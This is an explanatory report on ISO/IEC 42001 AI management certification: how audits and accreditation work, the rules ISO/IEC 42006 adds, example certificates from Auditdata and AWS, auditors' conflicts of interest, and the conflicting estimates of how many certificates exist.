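# ISO/IEC 42001 certification: who audits, who accredits the auditors, and how many certificates exist

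## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is and how an organisation gets one

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages the artificial intelligence (AI) that it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation that follows the standard can hire an outside firm to audit it. If the organisation passes, the firm issues a certificate valid for three years. Certification is voluntary, but DQS, a German firm that sells these audits, reports that customers and procurement departments increasingly ask AI suppliers for documented governance.

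ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like the better-known ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs part of its own affairs, whereas a product standard sets requirements for the product, such as how much weight a ladder must bear. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the text, defines a management system as the connected elements of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. The certificate covers the organisation's AI management system (AIMS), which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, records and reviews it uses to govern its AI.

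### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Their numbering and much of their wording match other ISO management system standards, so a company that already runs an information security management system can extend it to AI.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out what circumstances bear on its AI, who has a stake in it, and where the boundaries of the AIMS lie |
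| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Plan how to assess and treat AI risks, plan how to assess the impact of AI systems, set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents under control |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the risk assessments, risk treatment and impact assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, run internal audits, hold management reviews |
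| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and keep improving the AIMS |

Most of the material specific to AI is in clauses 6 and 8, which require two kinds of assessment. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could interfere with its objectives for AI and decides what to do about it. In the AI system impact assessment, it considers how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. If a company uses AI to screen job applications, its risk assessment might cover the model becoming less accurate as the job market changes, and its impact assessment would cover how a wrongful rejection affects an applicant.

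To treat the risks, the organisation selects controls from Annex A, which lists 38 under nine objectives (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). They cover areas including AI policies, the data that go into a system, and dealings with suppliers and customers. The organisation need not apply all 38. It lists the controls it applies and the ones it excludes, with reasons, in a Statement of Applicability. Two certified companies can therefore have different controls. They can also carry out the same control in different ways, because the standard deliberately avoids detailed guidance on management processes and leaves organisations free to use other frameworks and their own experience.

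The audit examines these processes and does not test a model. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks and opportunities across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. For AI that controls physical machinery, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) likewise separates conformity with the standard from the safety or security of the deployed system. Auditors may well read test results or even source code, but they do so to check whether the organisation followed its own procedures. An organisation can therefore be certified even if its model performs badly, as long as it has assessed the risk and treated it in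 the way its AIMS prescribes.

### Who stands behind a certificate

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a 51-page standard that it sells for 225 Swiss francs, but it does not certify organisations. Certification bodies, such as BSI, Schellman and SGS, audit organisations and issue the certificates. To protect the auditors' independence, the rules forbid certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from running those clients' internal audits.

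An accreditation body in turn checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial. ANAB does this in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. They assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general requirements for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), reproduces the rules of both standards clause by clause as a checklist for applicants.

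An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is accredited only if its issuer holds accreditation for that specific standard, though a firm can issue certificates without it. The American audit firm Linford & Company, for example, holds ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001. Its *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states that the firm has no accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and that certificates under its scheme will not be accredited until it does.

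A company that passes the audit receives a certification, while accreditation is for the auditor. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* advertises accreditation by the Italian body Accredia, which means that Accredia has assessed Bureau Veritas, its auditors and its procedures, but not its clients. Many press releases confuse the two terms and announce that a company has become "accredited" to ISO/IEC 42001.

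The world association of accreditation bodies is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). It succeeded the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Under Global ACI's mutual recognition arrangement, accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass accept one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Canada can then rely on a certificate from an issuer accredited by a body in Italy. IAF extended its arrangement one standard at a time. For example, IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) mentions that the occupational health standard ISO 45001 came out in 2018 and entered the arrangement in 2019. If Global ACI does the same, an accreditation body's recognition for quality management does not automatically extend to AI.

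### The three-year cycle

**Scoping.** The organisation applies to a certification body and proposes a scope, which lists the activities, services and sites the certificate will cover. It may leave out whole parts of its business, but the certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers outside services on which the AIMS depends, such as a shared data centre. The certification body must also ask whether the organisation intends to withhold confidential material, which can include source code and raw data. If it cannot audit the AIMS properly without that material, it must tell the organisation that no audit can take place until access is granted.

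**Stage 1** is the documentation audit. The auditors review the design of the AIMS in the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. They judge whether the client is ready for stage 2 and point out weaknesses that could count against it there. Linford & Company also uses stage 1 to confirm that the client has already run an internal audit, held management reviews and assessed its AI risks and impacts, so an organisation cannot go straight from writing its documents to the audit. Poor stage 1 results can postpone or cancel stage 2.

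In **stage 2**, the implementation audit, the auditors check whether the organisation does what its documents prescribe. They interview staff, watch processes and read records. Because they work from samples, they can miss a control failure outside the sample. The rules require them to tell the client that they sampled, both at the closing meeting and in a disclaimer in the audit report.

When an organisation does not meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity against that requirement, with supporting evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would be consulting. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the organisation has corrected every major nonconformity. If it cannot do so within six months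 of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For minor nonconformities, it only has to accept the organisation's plan for correcting them, so a newly certified organisation may still have known minor nonconformities.

People who took no part in the audit review the file and decide whether to grant the certificate. The three-year certification cycle starts with their decision.

**Surveillance audits.** The certification body returns at least once every calendar year except the renewal year, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. A surveillance audit is smaller than the initial audit and need not cover the full system, but it must always cover certain items, including the client's internal audits, complaint handling, progress on earlier nonconformities and public use of the certificate. If the client refuses these visits, or its AIMS fails seriously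 or persistently, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which is invalid during the suspension.

To renew a certificate, the auditors examine the whole AIMS again in the third year, before the certificate expires, and review its record over the cycle. If they have not finished by the expiry date, or a major nonconformity is still open, the certificate lapses. The certification body then has six months to complete the outstanding work and restore the certificate. If it misses that deadline, the client must go through at least a new stage 2 audit.

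The audit report is confidential unless the client agrees to release it. Outsiders usually see only the certificate, which is about a page long, but anyone may ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what its scope is.

### One certificate, line by line: Auditdata

Auditdata, a Danish firm that makes practice management software for hearing clinics, has published its short certificate, LL-C's *Certificate No. 450027* (2026).

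The certificate's opening lines identify the holder as Auditdata A/S, at one address in Copenhagen, and certify that its AI management system complies with ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The year refers to the standard's edition, the only one so far.

The next sentence on the certificate is "This certificate does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services." ISO/IEC 42006 requires every AIMS certificate to carry that information. Auditdata may tell its customers that it has a certified management system, but it may not put a mark on its software or word its advertising so that the software itself appears certified. Auditdata's *Responsible AI Starts With The Company Behind Your Software* (2026) respects this distinction in a heading that calls the standard a governance framework and "Not A Badge On A Product".

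The scope covers Auditdata's use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products" and its use of AI in consulting services and internal processes. Both parts describe Auditdata as a user of AI, and probably refer to programmers and consultants who work with AI tools. The scope doesn't name any AI product, although Auditdata advertises an AI-powered notes assistant on its website. The phrase about the operation of products might cover the assistant, but this is unclear from the certificate alone, so a clinic would have to ask.

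The scope line also cites version 02 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The code below it, DN03038/02, is that document's number, according to Auditdata's compliance page. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state the version, which matters because the Statement of Applicability determines what the auditors held the company to. A reader who has only the certificate cannot tell which of the 38 controls Auditdata applies and which it has excluded.

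The auditors' last day on site was 2 April 2026, three weeks after the date of the Statement of Applicability, and the certification decision came on 9 April. That is also the first date of issue, so this is an initial certification and not a renewal. The certificate does not record how many nonconformities the auditors found. They probably found no major ones, because the week before the decision left little time to correct one and have the correction verified. Minor ones would not have delayed the decision. The first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027, the end of the 12 months that the rules allow, and the certificate runs until 8 April 2029.

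Logos aside, the certificate does not state its issuer, but other details are enough to identify it as LL-C, a certification body with a company in Prague. The certificate names Roberto Velasco Compeán as the person who approved it and gives a code that readers can verify on LL-C's website. The same website and much the same wording appear on LL-C's *Certificate No. 42016649*, an information security certificate for the Czech state medicines agency.

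The accreditation is harder to establish, because the certificate's wording names no accreditation body. The Czech Accreditation Institute, the national body, renewed the accreditation of LL-C's Czech company six weeks before the Auditdata decision. Its *Certificate of Accreditation No. 88/2026* (2026) covers seven management system standards, including ones for quality, information security and food safety, but not ISO/IEC 42001. LL-C may hold a further accreditation from another body, but a reader who has only the certificate's text cannot treat it as an accredited certificate.

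### A second example: Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, defined the scope of its certificate by named services instead of activities. In November 2024 it announced what it called an accredited certification for four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers build applications on large AI models; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Customers can tell from this list whether a service they buy is within the scope, which they cannot tell from Auditdata's wording. The certificate is still not a product certificate, because the auditors assessed how AWS manages the four services. The rule against product labels applies to AWS as it does to Auditdata.

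AWS completed its first surveillance audit a year later, in November 2025, "with no findings", according to the company's compliance manager Atulsing Patil (Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). In everyday use, the phrase means that the auditors recorded no nonconformities, major or minor, although under ISO/IEC 17021-1 findings also include records of conformity. The auditors checked a sample, and the audit did not have to cover the full AIMS. The result is a good one for AWS's procedures, but the auditors did not set out to measure how often Transcribe transcribes speech incorrectly or a model on Bedrock gives a harmful answer.

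## How Schellman, BSI and other certifiers were accredited

Certification bodies could sell audits against ISO/IEC 42001 as soon as it was published on 18 December 2023. Accreditation took longer because the accreditation bodies first had to decide how to assess auditors of AI management. ANAB accredited its first certification body after nine months, and UKAS did so after almost two years.

### The first accreditations: ANAB and RvA

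ANAB opened its programme in January 2024. Fifteen certification bodies had applied by the time the first few were nearing the end of the process, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from ANSI, ANAB's parent organisation. Schellman (2024), an American accounting and audit firm, announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first to hold ANAB's accreditation, but did not claim to be the first in the world.

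ANAB accredited A-LIGN, another American audit firm, in October. A-LIGN had issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a month earlier, to the AI video company Synthesia. Once accredited, it announced that Synthesia and its other customers would now have accredited certification. Accreditation bodies watch applicants audit real clients before they decide, so an applicant needs clients before it is accredited. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the issue date of an early certificate whether it is accredited today.

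In the Netherlands, RvA accredited BSI, the British standards and certification company. The accreditation is usually dated to December 2024, as in *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a report by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of suppliers' AI certification claims. BSI's later announcements confirm the accreditation but not the month, so the date is less certain than Schellman's. RvA has also accredited DNV, a Norwegian company best known for classifying ships.

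### The UKAS pilot

In its first call for expressions of interest, with a deadline of 31 March 2024, UKAS asked certification bodies how many clients they expected, when those clients would be ready for an audit, and how many unaccredited certificates they had already issued. It also warned them that a pilot would carry a development fee on top of the normal assessment fees.

Six certification bodies applied to UKAS, according to *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation*, a notice from the British trade association BMTA. UKAS was still working out what its assessors needed to know and hoped to start assessments in autumn 2024. Its *Second call for expression of interest* ran until 30 June 2025.

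By September 2025, UKAS had named seven certification bodies that were close to completing accreditation: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Twelve more were less far along. UKAS assessors were watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

On 17 November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the "first Certified Body in the world accredited by" UKAS, and UKAS confirms that this was its first accreditation for the standard. The claim covers only UKAS accreditation, since Schellman had already been working under ANAB's for more than a year. On 10 March 2026, BSI added ANAB's accreditation (BSI, 2026), which made it the first certification body to hold all three.

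Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) shows that ISOQAR had its accreditation by 9 March 2026. LRQA has announced its accreditation without giving a date. TÜV UK had its accreditation by 8 June, the date of its UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026). UKAS has since closed the pilot and handed the work to its regular operations team. Applications remain open, according to UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance*.

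LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025) for ANS, a British IT services company, is dated 19 September 2025, two months before UKAS accredited anyone for ISO/IEC 42001, so ANS's first certificate cannot have been UKAS-accredited. In July 2026 LRQA issued a replacement, *Certificate of Approval* (2026), with a new number but the same original approval and expiry dates. LRQA may have reissued it because UKAS had since accredited LRQA, but a change in ANS's details would also have required a new certificate.

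### Other entrants

The other certifiers come from several industries. DEKRA, which issued the announcement *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), is a German group known for vehicle inspection, and Sensiba is a Californian accounting firm. DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars were already certifying other management systems. Most of these certifiers went to ANAB for accreditation, but Bureau Veritas went to Italy's Accredia.

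| Certification body | Accreditation body | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman | ANAB | Announced 24 September 2024 |
| A-LIGN | ANAB | October 2024 |
| BSI | RvA, UKAS, ANAB | December 2024 (per Tesseract Academy), November 2025, March 2026 |
| DEKRA | ANAB | Announced 4 November 2025 |
| DQS | ANAB | Announced 26 February 2026 |
| ISOQAR | UKAS | Reported 9 March 2026 |
| TÜV UK | UKAS | By 8 June 2026 |
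| LRQA | UKAS | Announcement undated |
| DNV | RvA | Announcement undated |
| Perry Johnson Registrars | ANAB | Announcement undated |
| Sensiba | ANAB | Announcement undated |
| Bureau Veritas | Accredia | Undated |

Six more applications for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation are pending at ANAB, which publishes pending applications so that outsiders can comment. The oldest, from ControlCase in Virginia, dates from March 2025, and the newest, from TUV USA, dates from November 2026.

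### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Most of these certifiers were accredited while the rules were still changing. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, leaves each body to define what its auditors must know about a given type of management system and how long an audit should take. ISO/IEC 42006, published on 7 July 2025, sets minimum requirements for auditing AI management systems. NABCB's checklist shows these added requirements in red.

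Every auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits. They need either ten audit days or three management system audits within five years, but these can be audits of quality or information security.

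The audit team must collectively know all the Annex A controls, machine learning methods, software development, and how to assess bias and data quality, but no single auditor needs to know all of it. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the client's AIMS. This is probably the most demanding requirement. One year of AI-related work is a low bar for it, although the certification body can send technical experts to advise the auditors.

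ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex for calculating how long an audit must take. The calculation depends on whether the client produces, provides or uses AI, or does several of these. The certification body may divide the total among its auditors but may not reduce it, and it must add time to evaluate the correction of nonconformities. Certification bodies largely charge by the day, so without a common minimum they could undercut one another by auditing less.

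ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids certification bodies from selling management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 spells out how the ban applies to AI and related fields, and rules out serving as the client's external data protection officer. A certification body may not get around the ban on internal audits by calling one an "inspection" or an "assessment". It also may not run a preliminary exercise that justifies a shorter certification audit.

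The rules do allow public training courses with generic content, and a preliminary check done only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready. LRQA, for example, advertises training and gap analysis alongside certification. Under this exception, a certifier can use a gap analysis to tell a client that it is not ready, but cannot advise the client on how to become ready. It must be hard for outsiders to check whether a certifier keeps to this limit.

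A certification body may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 certification work to another organisation, although it may contract individual freelance auditors. It must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

### Moving earlier certifiers to the new rules

IAF (2025) reported that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, before the final text was published. The council then started moving that body to the published edition, which it uses to assess all later applicants.

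NABCB in India also started from the draft. The January 2026 edition of its *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) still carried a note that the draft would apply until the final version came out, although the final version had been out for six months. Read literally, the note meant that the final version already applied, but a certification body could easily have misread it. NABCB removed the ambiguity in April by naming the 2025 edition.

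ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025 among its requirements, along with ANAB's Accreditation Rule 59. The page gives no deadline for meeting ISO/IEC 42006 to certification bodies that ANAB accredited before July 2025, such as Schellman and A-LIGN. Customers of these firms can ask when the firm completed the change to the new standard.

ISO/IEC 42006 has its own transition rule for audit team leaders. A team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but few people had when the standard came out. Three information security audits can therefore count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. Team leaders who qualify this way still need a year of AI-related work.

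### Nineteen months of early certificates

ISO/IEC 42006 was published nearly nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy says the certificates issued in between had "no scheme behind them".

This is an exaggeration, at least for accredited certificates. ISO/IEC 17021-1 was in force the whole time and already required a two-stage audit, competent auditors and a certification decision by people who had not done the audit. The Canadian accreditation body was also applying the draft AI rules. Tesseract Academy concedes further down that accreditation bodies used earlier, more general requirements and that early certificates are not worthless.

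Without a common minimum, two accredited certification bodies could still require very different levels of AI experience from their auditors and allow very different amounts of audit time for similar clients. Buyers could not see these differences on the certificate.

Unaccredited certificates are the bigger concern. ANAB-accredited certificates were not available until 24 September 2024, and UKAS-accredited ones not until November 2025. Certification bodies, including A-LIGN and LRQA, issued certificates before any accreditation body had approved their work on AI. In both of its calls for interest, UKAS asked applicants how many they had issued. BSI's 2025 announcement mentions fears of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers, though BSI benefits when customers insist on accreditation.

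Certificates last three years, so any issued before ISO/IEC 42006 came out will expire by July 2028. Until then, accredited certification bodies can apply the new rules to those clients during yearly surveillance audits.

### Does the UKAS register list ISO/IEC 42001?

Tesseract Academy reported in August 2026 that buyers in Britain could not look up whether a certification body was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. It had downloaded 9,278 records from the UKAS register through its API and searched them for "42001". It found no matches, although BSI had announced its accreditation nine months earlier, and concluded that buyers would have to ask the certification body directly.

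UKAS's documents contradict the broad version of this claim. The *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) that UKAS issued to BSI on 17 April lists ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in its summary. According to a separate page, UKAS assessed BSI against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006:2025, for clients that develop, produce, provide or use AI. The June schedule for TÜV UK has an equivalent page. Both schedules predate Tesseract Academy's report.

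The most likely explanation is that Tesseract Academy searched the register's structured data, while the information was in the schedules, which are PDF files. Its narrower finding, that the register held no "machine readable trace" of the accreditation, may well be correct. That would make it harder to check hundreds of suppliers automatically, which is the kind of work Tesseract Academy sells. Anyone checking a single certificate can open the issuer's schedule and look for the standard.

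### Clients choose and pay their auditors

Even with accreditation, the organisation that wants the certificate chooses and pays the certification body, so an auditor who is too strict could lose the client.

The best-known test of this problem is a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results for 473 plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

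Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each change.

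ISO/IEC 42001 certification looks more like the arrangement that failed, because nobody assigns certification bodies at random or pays them from a pool. The client also learns the auditors' names in advance and can object to them, although the certification body only has to act on a valid objection.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has other rules to limit the conflict of interest. A certification body must examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It must keep anyone who has advised a client off that client's audit, normally for two years, and it must consult interested parties about threats to its independence. A colleague who did not carry out the audit must make the certification decision, which provides a check on lenient auditors, but that colleague depends on the same fees.

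The closest counterpart to Gujarat's repeated measurements is the witnessed audit, in which an assessor from the accreditation body watches the auditors at work. It is a weaker check because the auditors know they are being watched, whereas those in Gujarat could not know which measurements someone would repeat. Accreditation bodies also depend on fees from the certifiers they assess, as UKAS's charges for its pilot illustrate, so they have the same conflict of interest as the certifiers.

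The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt their reports, even when a regulator oversees them, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how often ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are too lenient. A pollution auditor reports a measurement that someone else can repeat, and many of the false readings were made up or altered to fall below the limit. An AIMS auditor mostly judges whether a risk assessment is adequate or a procedure works, so there is less opportunity to falsify results but more to judge generously, which is harder to detect. The client also has less reason to want a false result, because it can usually correct a nonconformity and still get its certificate.

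A buyer who relies on a certificate may also have little recourse if the audit was poor. LRQA states on its certificates for ANS that it is not liable for losses from relying on the document, except to someone who has signed a contract with it. Normally the certified company has such a contract and its customers do not.

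## How many certificates there are: the ISO Survey and the competing counts

ISO counted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for the first time in the 2025 edition of the ISO Survey, its yearly count of valid accredited certificates to its management system standards. Global ACI's announcement *ISO Survey 2025* (12 October 2026) reports that the figures are as of 31 December 2025 and that the only other standard added was ISO 37301, which covers compliance with laws and other obligations.

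The figures that Global ACI highlights cover only the three largest standards, which do not include ISO/IEC 42001. Industry coverage does not seem to give the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or sites, or the countries with the most, so anyone who needs the official figures will have to look in ISO's own tables. Accredia's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the national summary for Italy, breaks down certified sites by nine standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

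Certificate counts for other standards at least give a sense of scale. The 2024 figures below come from *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certification body Global STD.

| Standard | Certificates, end of 2024 | Certificates, end of 2025 | Sites, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1,474,118 | 1,611,729 | 2,419,972 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 676,232 | 739,390 | 1,246,566 |
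| ISO 45001 (health and safety at work) | 542,527 | 599,532 | 1,011,191 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 96,709 | – | – |
| All surveyed standards | about 2.96 million | over 3.28 million | over 5.25 million |

ISO 9001 accounts for about half of all certificates, and the top three standards together account for about 90%. That leaves about 330,000 certificates for all other standards, including those for information security, so nobody can work out the ISO/IEC 42001 figure by subtraction.

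ISO/IEC 27001 is the closest comparison, because many of the same companies and auditors use it. It came out in 2005 and had 44,486 certificates at the end of 2020, according to ISO. By the end of 2024, it had more than twice as many.

### What the survey counts

The survey counts a certificate only if its issuer is accredited by a body that has signed Global ACI's mutual recognition arrangement and the certificate is still valid on 31 December. In its tables for 2022, ISO specified that the certification body must have issued the certificate in that year or the previous two, which matches the three-year life of a certificate.

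The ISO Survey leaves out expired and unaccredited certificates. Excluding unaccredited certificates matters more for ISO/IEC 42001 than for older standards, because some certification bodies issued certificates before they were accredited. For example, if LRQA was not accredited by the end of 2025, its certificate for the IT company ANS should not be in the 2025 count. It could then enter the 2026 count, even though ANS was already certified.

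Counting certificates is also different from counting companies. In Italy, Accredia counts certified companies, sites and certificates separately. A company is a legal entity with its own tax code. A site is one of its offices, departments or production units, and a company can have many. A certificate is a record with its own code and date of first issue. Across all the surveyed standards worldwide, there are about 1.6 sites for every certificate.

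Large groups can hold several certificates to the same standard. KPMG International (2025), which coordinates the KPMG accounting firms, announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 31 December 2025, after KPMG firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had obtained theirs. That made at least five certified entities in what a client might consider one organisation. A certificate bearing a group's name may also cover only part of the group. The certificate that Certiquality (2025) issued to EY S.p.A. covers one Italian company in the EY accounting group.

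Adding up the counts for different standards can also overstate the number of certified sites. Accredia's figures for its nine standards add up to about 321,000 sites, but its total is 243,360, presumably because Accredia counts sites with more than one certification only once in the total. By the same logic, 3.28 million certificates belong to far fewer than 3.28 million organisations.

The number of certificates is an even less reliable guide to the number of AI systems. AWS's certificate covers four named services, while Auditdata's names no AI product. The survey also does not weight certificates by how much AI their holders run. IAS, an advertising measurement company that processes more than 280 billion transactions a day, adds one certificate to the count, the same as a consultancy whose staff use a chatbot.

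### CertSearch, the database behind the count

For most of its history the survey was a questionnaire. The oil company Mobil started it in 1990 and ISO took it over in 1996, according to Harmes-Liedtke (2020) in *QI Data*. Every year ISO asked accredited certification bodies for their numbers, and some did not answer. In 2019 these included important certifiers from Japan, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. Some that answered confused certificates with sites, so from 2018 ISO asked for the two separately.

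The gaps could be large enough to distort the world total. Kline points out in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that China, which had almost a third of all certificates in 2019, did not report for 2023. The next year's survey showed ISO 9001 certificates rising 76%, from 837,978 to 1,474,118. Most of the increase probably came from more complete data, since the first figure excluded China and the second, according to Global STD, used a new source, CertSearch.

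CertSearch is the accreditation bodies' global database of accredited management system certificates. IAF set it up, and Global ACI now links to it from its website. Certification bodies supply the records. A user can search by company name or certificate number to check whether a certificate is valid, which standard it covers, who issued it and which accreditation body accredited the issuer. Auditdata's certificate doesn't name an accreditation body, but a matching entry in CertSearch would show that the certificate is accredited. A missing entry would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because the certifier might not have uploaded it yet.

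The public can use CertSearch to check a single supplier's certificate, but not to list every certificate from a given certifier, such as Schellman. The reason is probably commercial, since Harmes-Liedtke reports that many certifiers treat their client data as a trade secret that competitors could use to poach clients. ISO withheld the names of the certifiers that answered its questionnaire for the same reason. Outsiders therefore cannot recount the survey's figures or check a certifier's claim to have issued more ISO/IEC 42001 certificates than its rivals.

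### The unofficial counts

While there was no official figure, companies that sell ISO/IEC 42001 services or hold a certificate made their own claims, which are not evidence of how many certificates existed. At least four figures circulated in 2026: over 100 certified organisations in January, fewer than 500 early in the year, about 350 by mid-year, and fewer than 400 in October.

The figure of 350 appears in *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), an article by NovelVista, which sells training for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. NovelVista attributes the figure to unnamed "industry compilations" and warns readers not to present it as an official statistic.

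"Fewer than 400" comes from a press release by Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, which announced its own certification on 6 October 2026. The release, which LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026) reproduces, gives no source for the figure. Aventra may have rounded up the figure of 350, which was already circulating. It also had a reason to prefer a low number, because a rare certificate is better advertising. The two figures from the start of the year are harder to trace.

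All four figures could be true at once. They would be if, for example, 250 organisations had certificates in January, 350 in June and 390 in October. But this consistency is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because "over 100" and "fewer than 500" are compatible with almost any number in between.

Comparing them with the official figure is harder, because ISO counts accredited certificates at the end of 2025, while the two later estimates are for certified organisations in mid-2026 or October 2026, apparently including those with unaccredited certificates. The earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates date from 2024 and run until 2027, so hardly any can have expired by October 2026. Apart from a few withdrawals, the total can only have gone up since ISO's count, which makes a rough test possible.

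An official figure well above 400 certificates would refute the estimates, but a lower one would not confirm them. For example, if ISO's tables showed 1,000 certificates at the end of 2025, Aventra's claim of fewer than 400 organisations could be true only if each held more than 2.5 certificates on average. Some groups, such as KPMG, have several, but most organisations need only one, so the claim would almost certainly be false. If the tables showed 300, an estimate of 350 organisations six months later would be plausible.

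The estimates are probably too low. Whoever compiled them could not list certificates from CertSearch and most likely relied on public announcements. That method misses any company that did not announce its certificate, or announced it only in Chinese or another language the compilers did not search. Including unaccredited certificates would inflate the estimates, but probably by less.

NovelVista also claims that ISO keeps no official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. This was true when NovelVista updated the article in August 2026, because ISO's 2024 survey covered 16 standards and ISO/IEC 42001 was not among them, but the claim has been out of date since October. NovelVista's explanation, that independent certification bodies rather than ISO issue the certificates, was never a good one, because the same is true of ISO 9001, whose certificates ISO has counted for decades. NovelVista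 is also wrong that there is no official global register, since CertSearch is one, at least for accredited certificates.

### Growth since 2024

The standard was two weeks old at the end of 2023, so the number of certificates was practically zero. The official figure for the end of 2025 therefore reflects two years of growth, but it doesn't show how much came in each year. The unofficial counts can't fill that gap, because they come from different sources and may not count the same things. Calculating the first official growth rate will require the survey of 31 December 2026, which should come out in autumn 2027 if ISO keeps to its recent timetable.

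Even that rate could overstate new adoption. IAF reported that certificates to ISO 45001, the health and safety standard, increased by 392% in 2020, two years after the standard came out. Many companies were replacing certificates to an older standard, OHSAS 18001, so the increase greatly overstated how many had newly taken up health and safety management. ISO/IEC 42001 has no predecessor, but late accreditation could have a similar but smaller effect, because certificates like the one for ANS enter the count even though the client isn't new.

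A small first count would not mean the standard had failed. Accredia counted 823 certified sites in 2022, the first year of Italy's certificate for gender equality management, and 46,008 three years later.

### Sectors and regions

Many of the companies that have publicly announced certification sell software or IT services. TÜV SÜD certified Vocalbeats.AI, a Singaporean app developer, according to The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026). The Italian IT company Exprivia completed its certification in July 2026. 42Gears, which makes software for managing companies' phones and tablets, has also been certified, according to IT Business Net's *42Gears Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* (2026).

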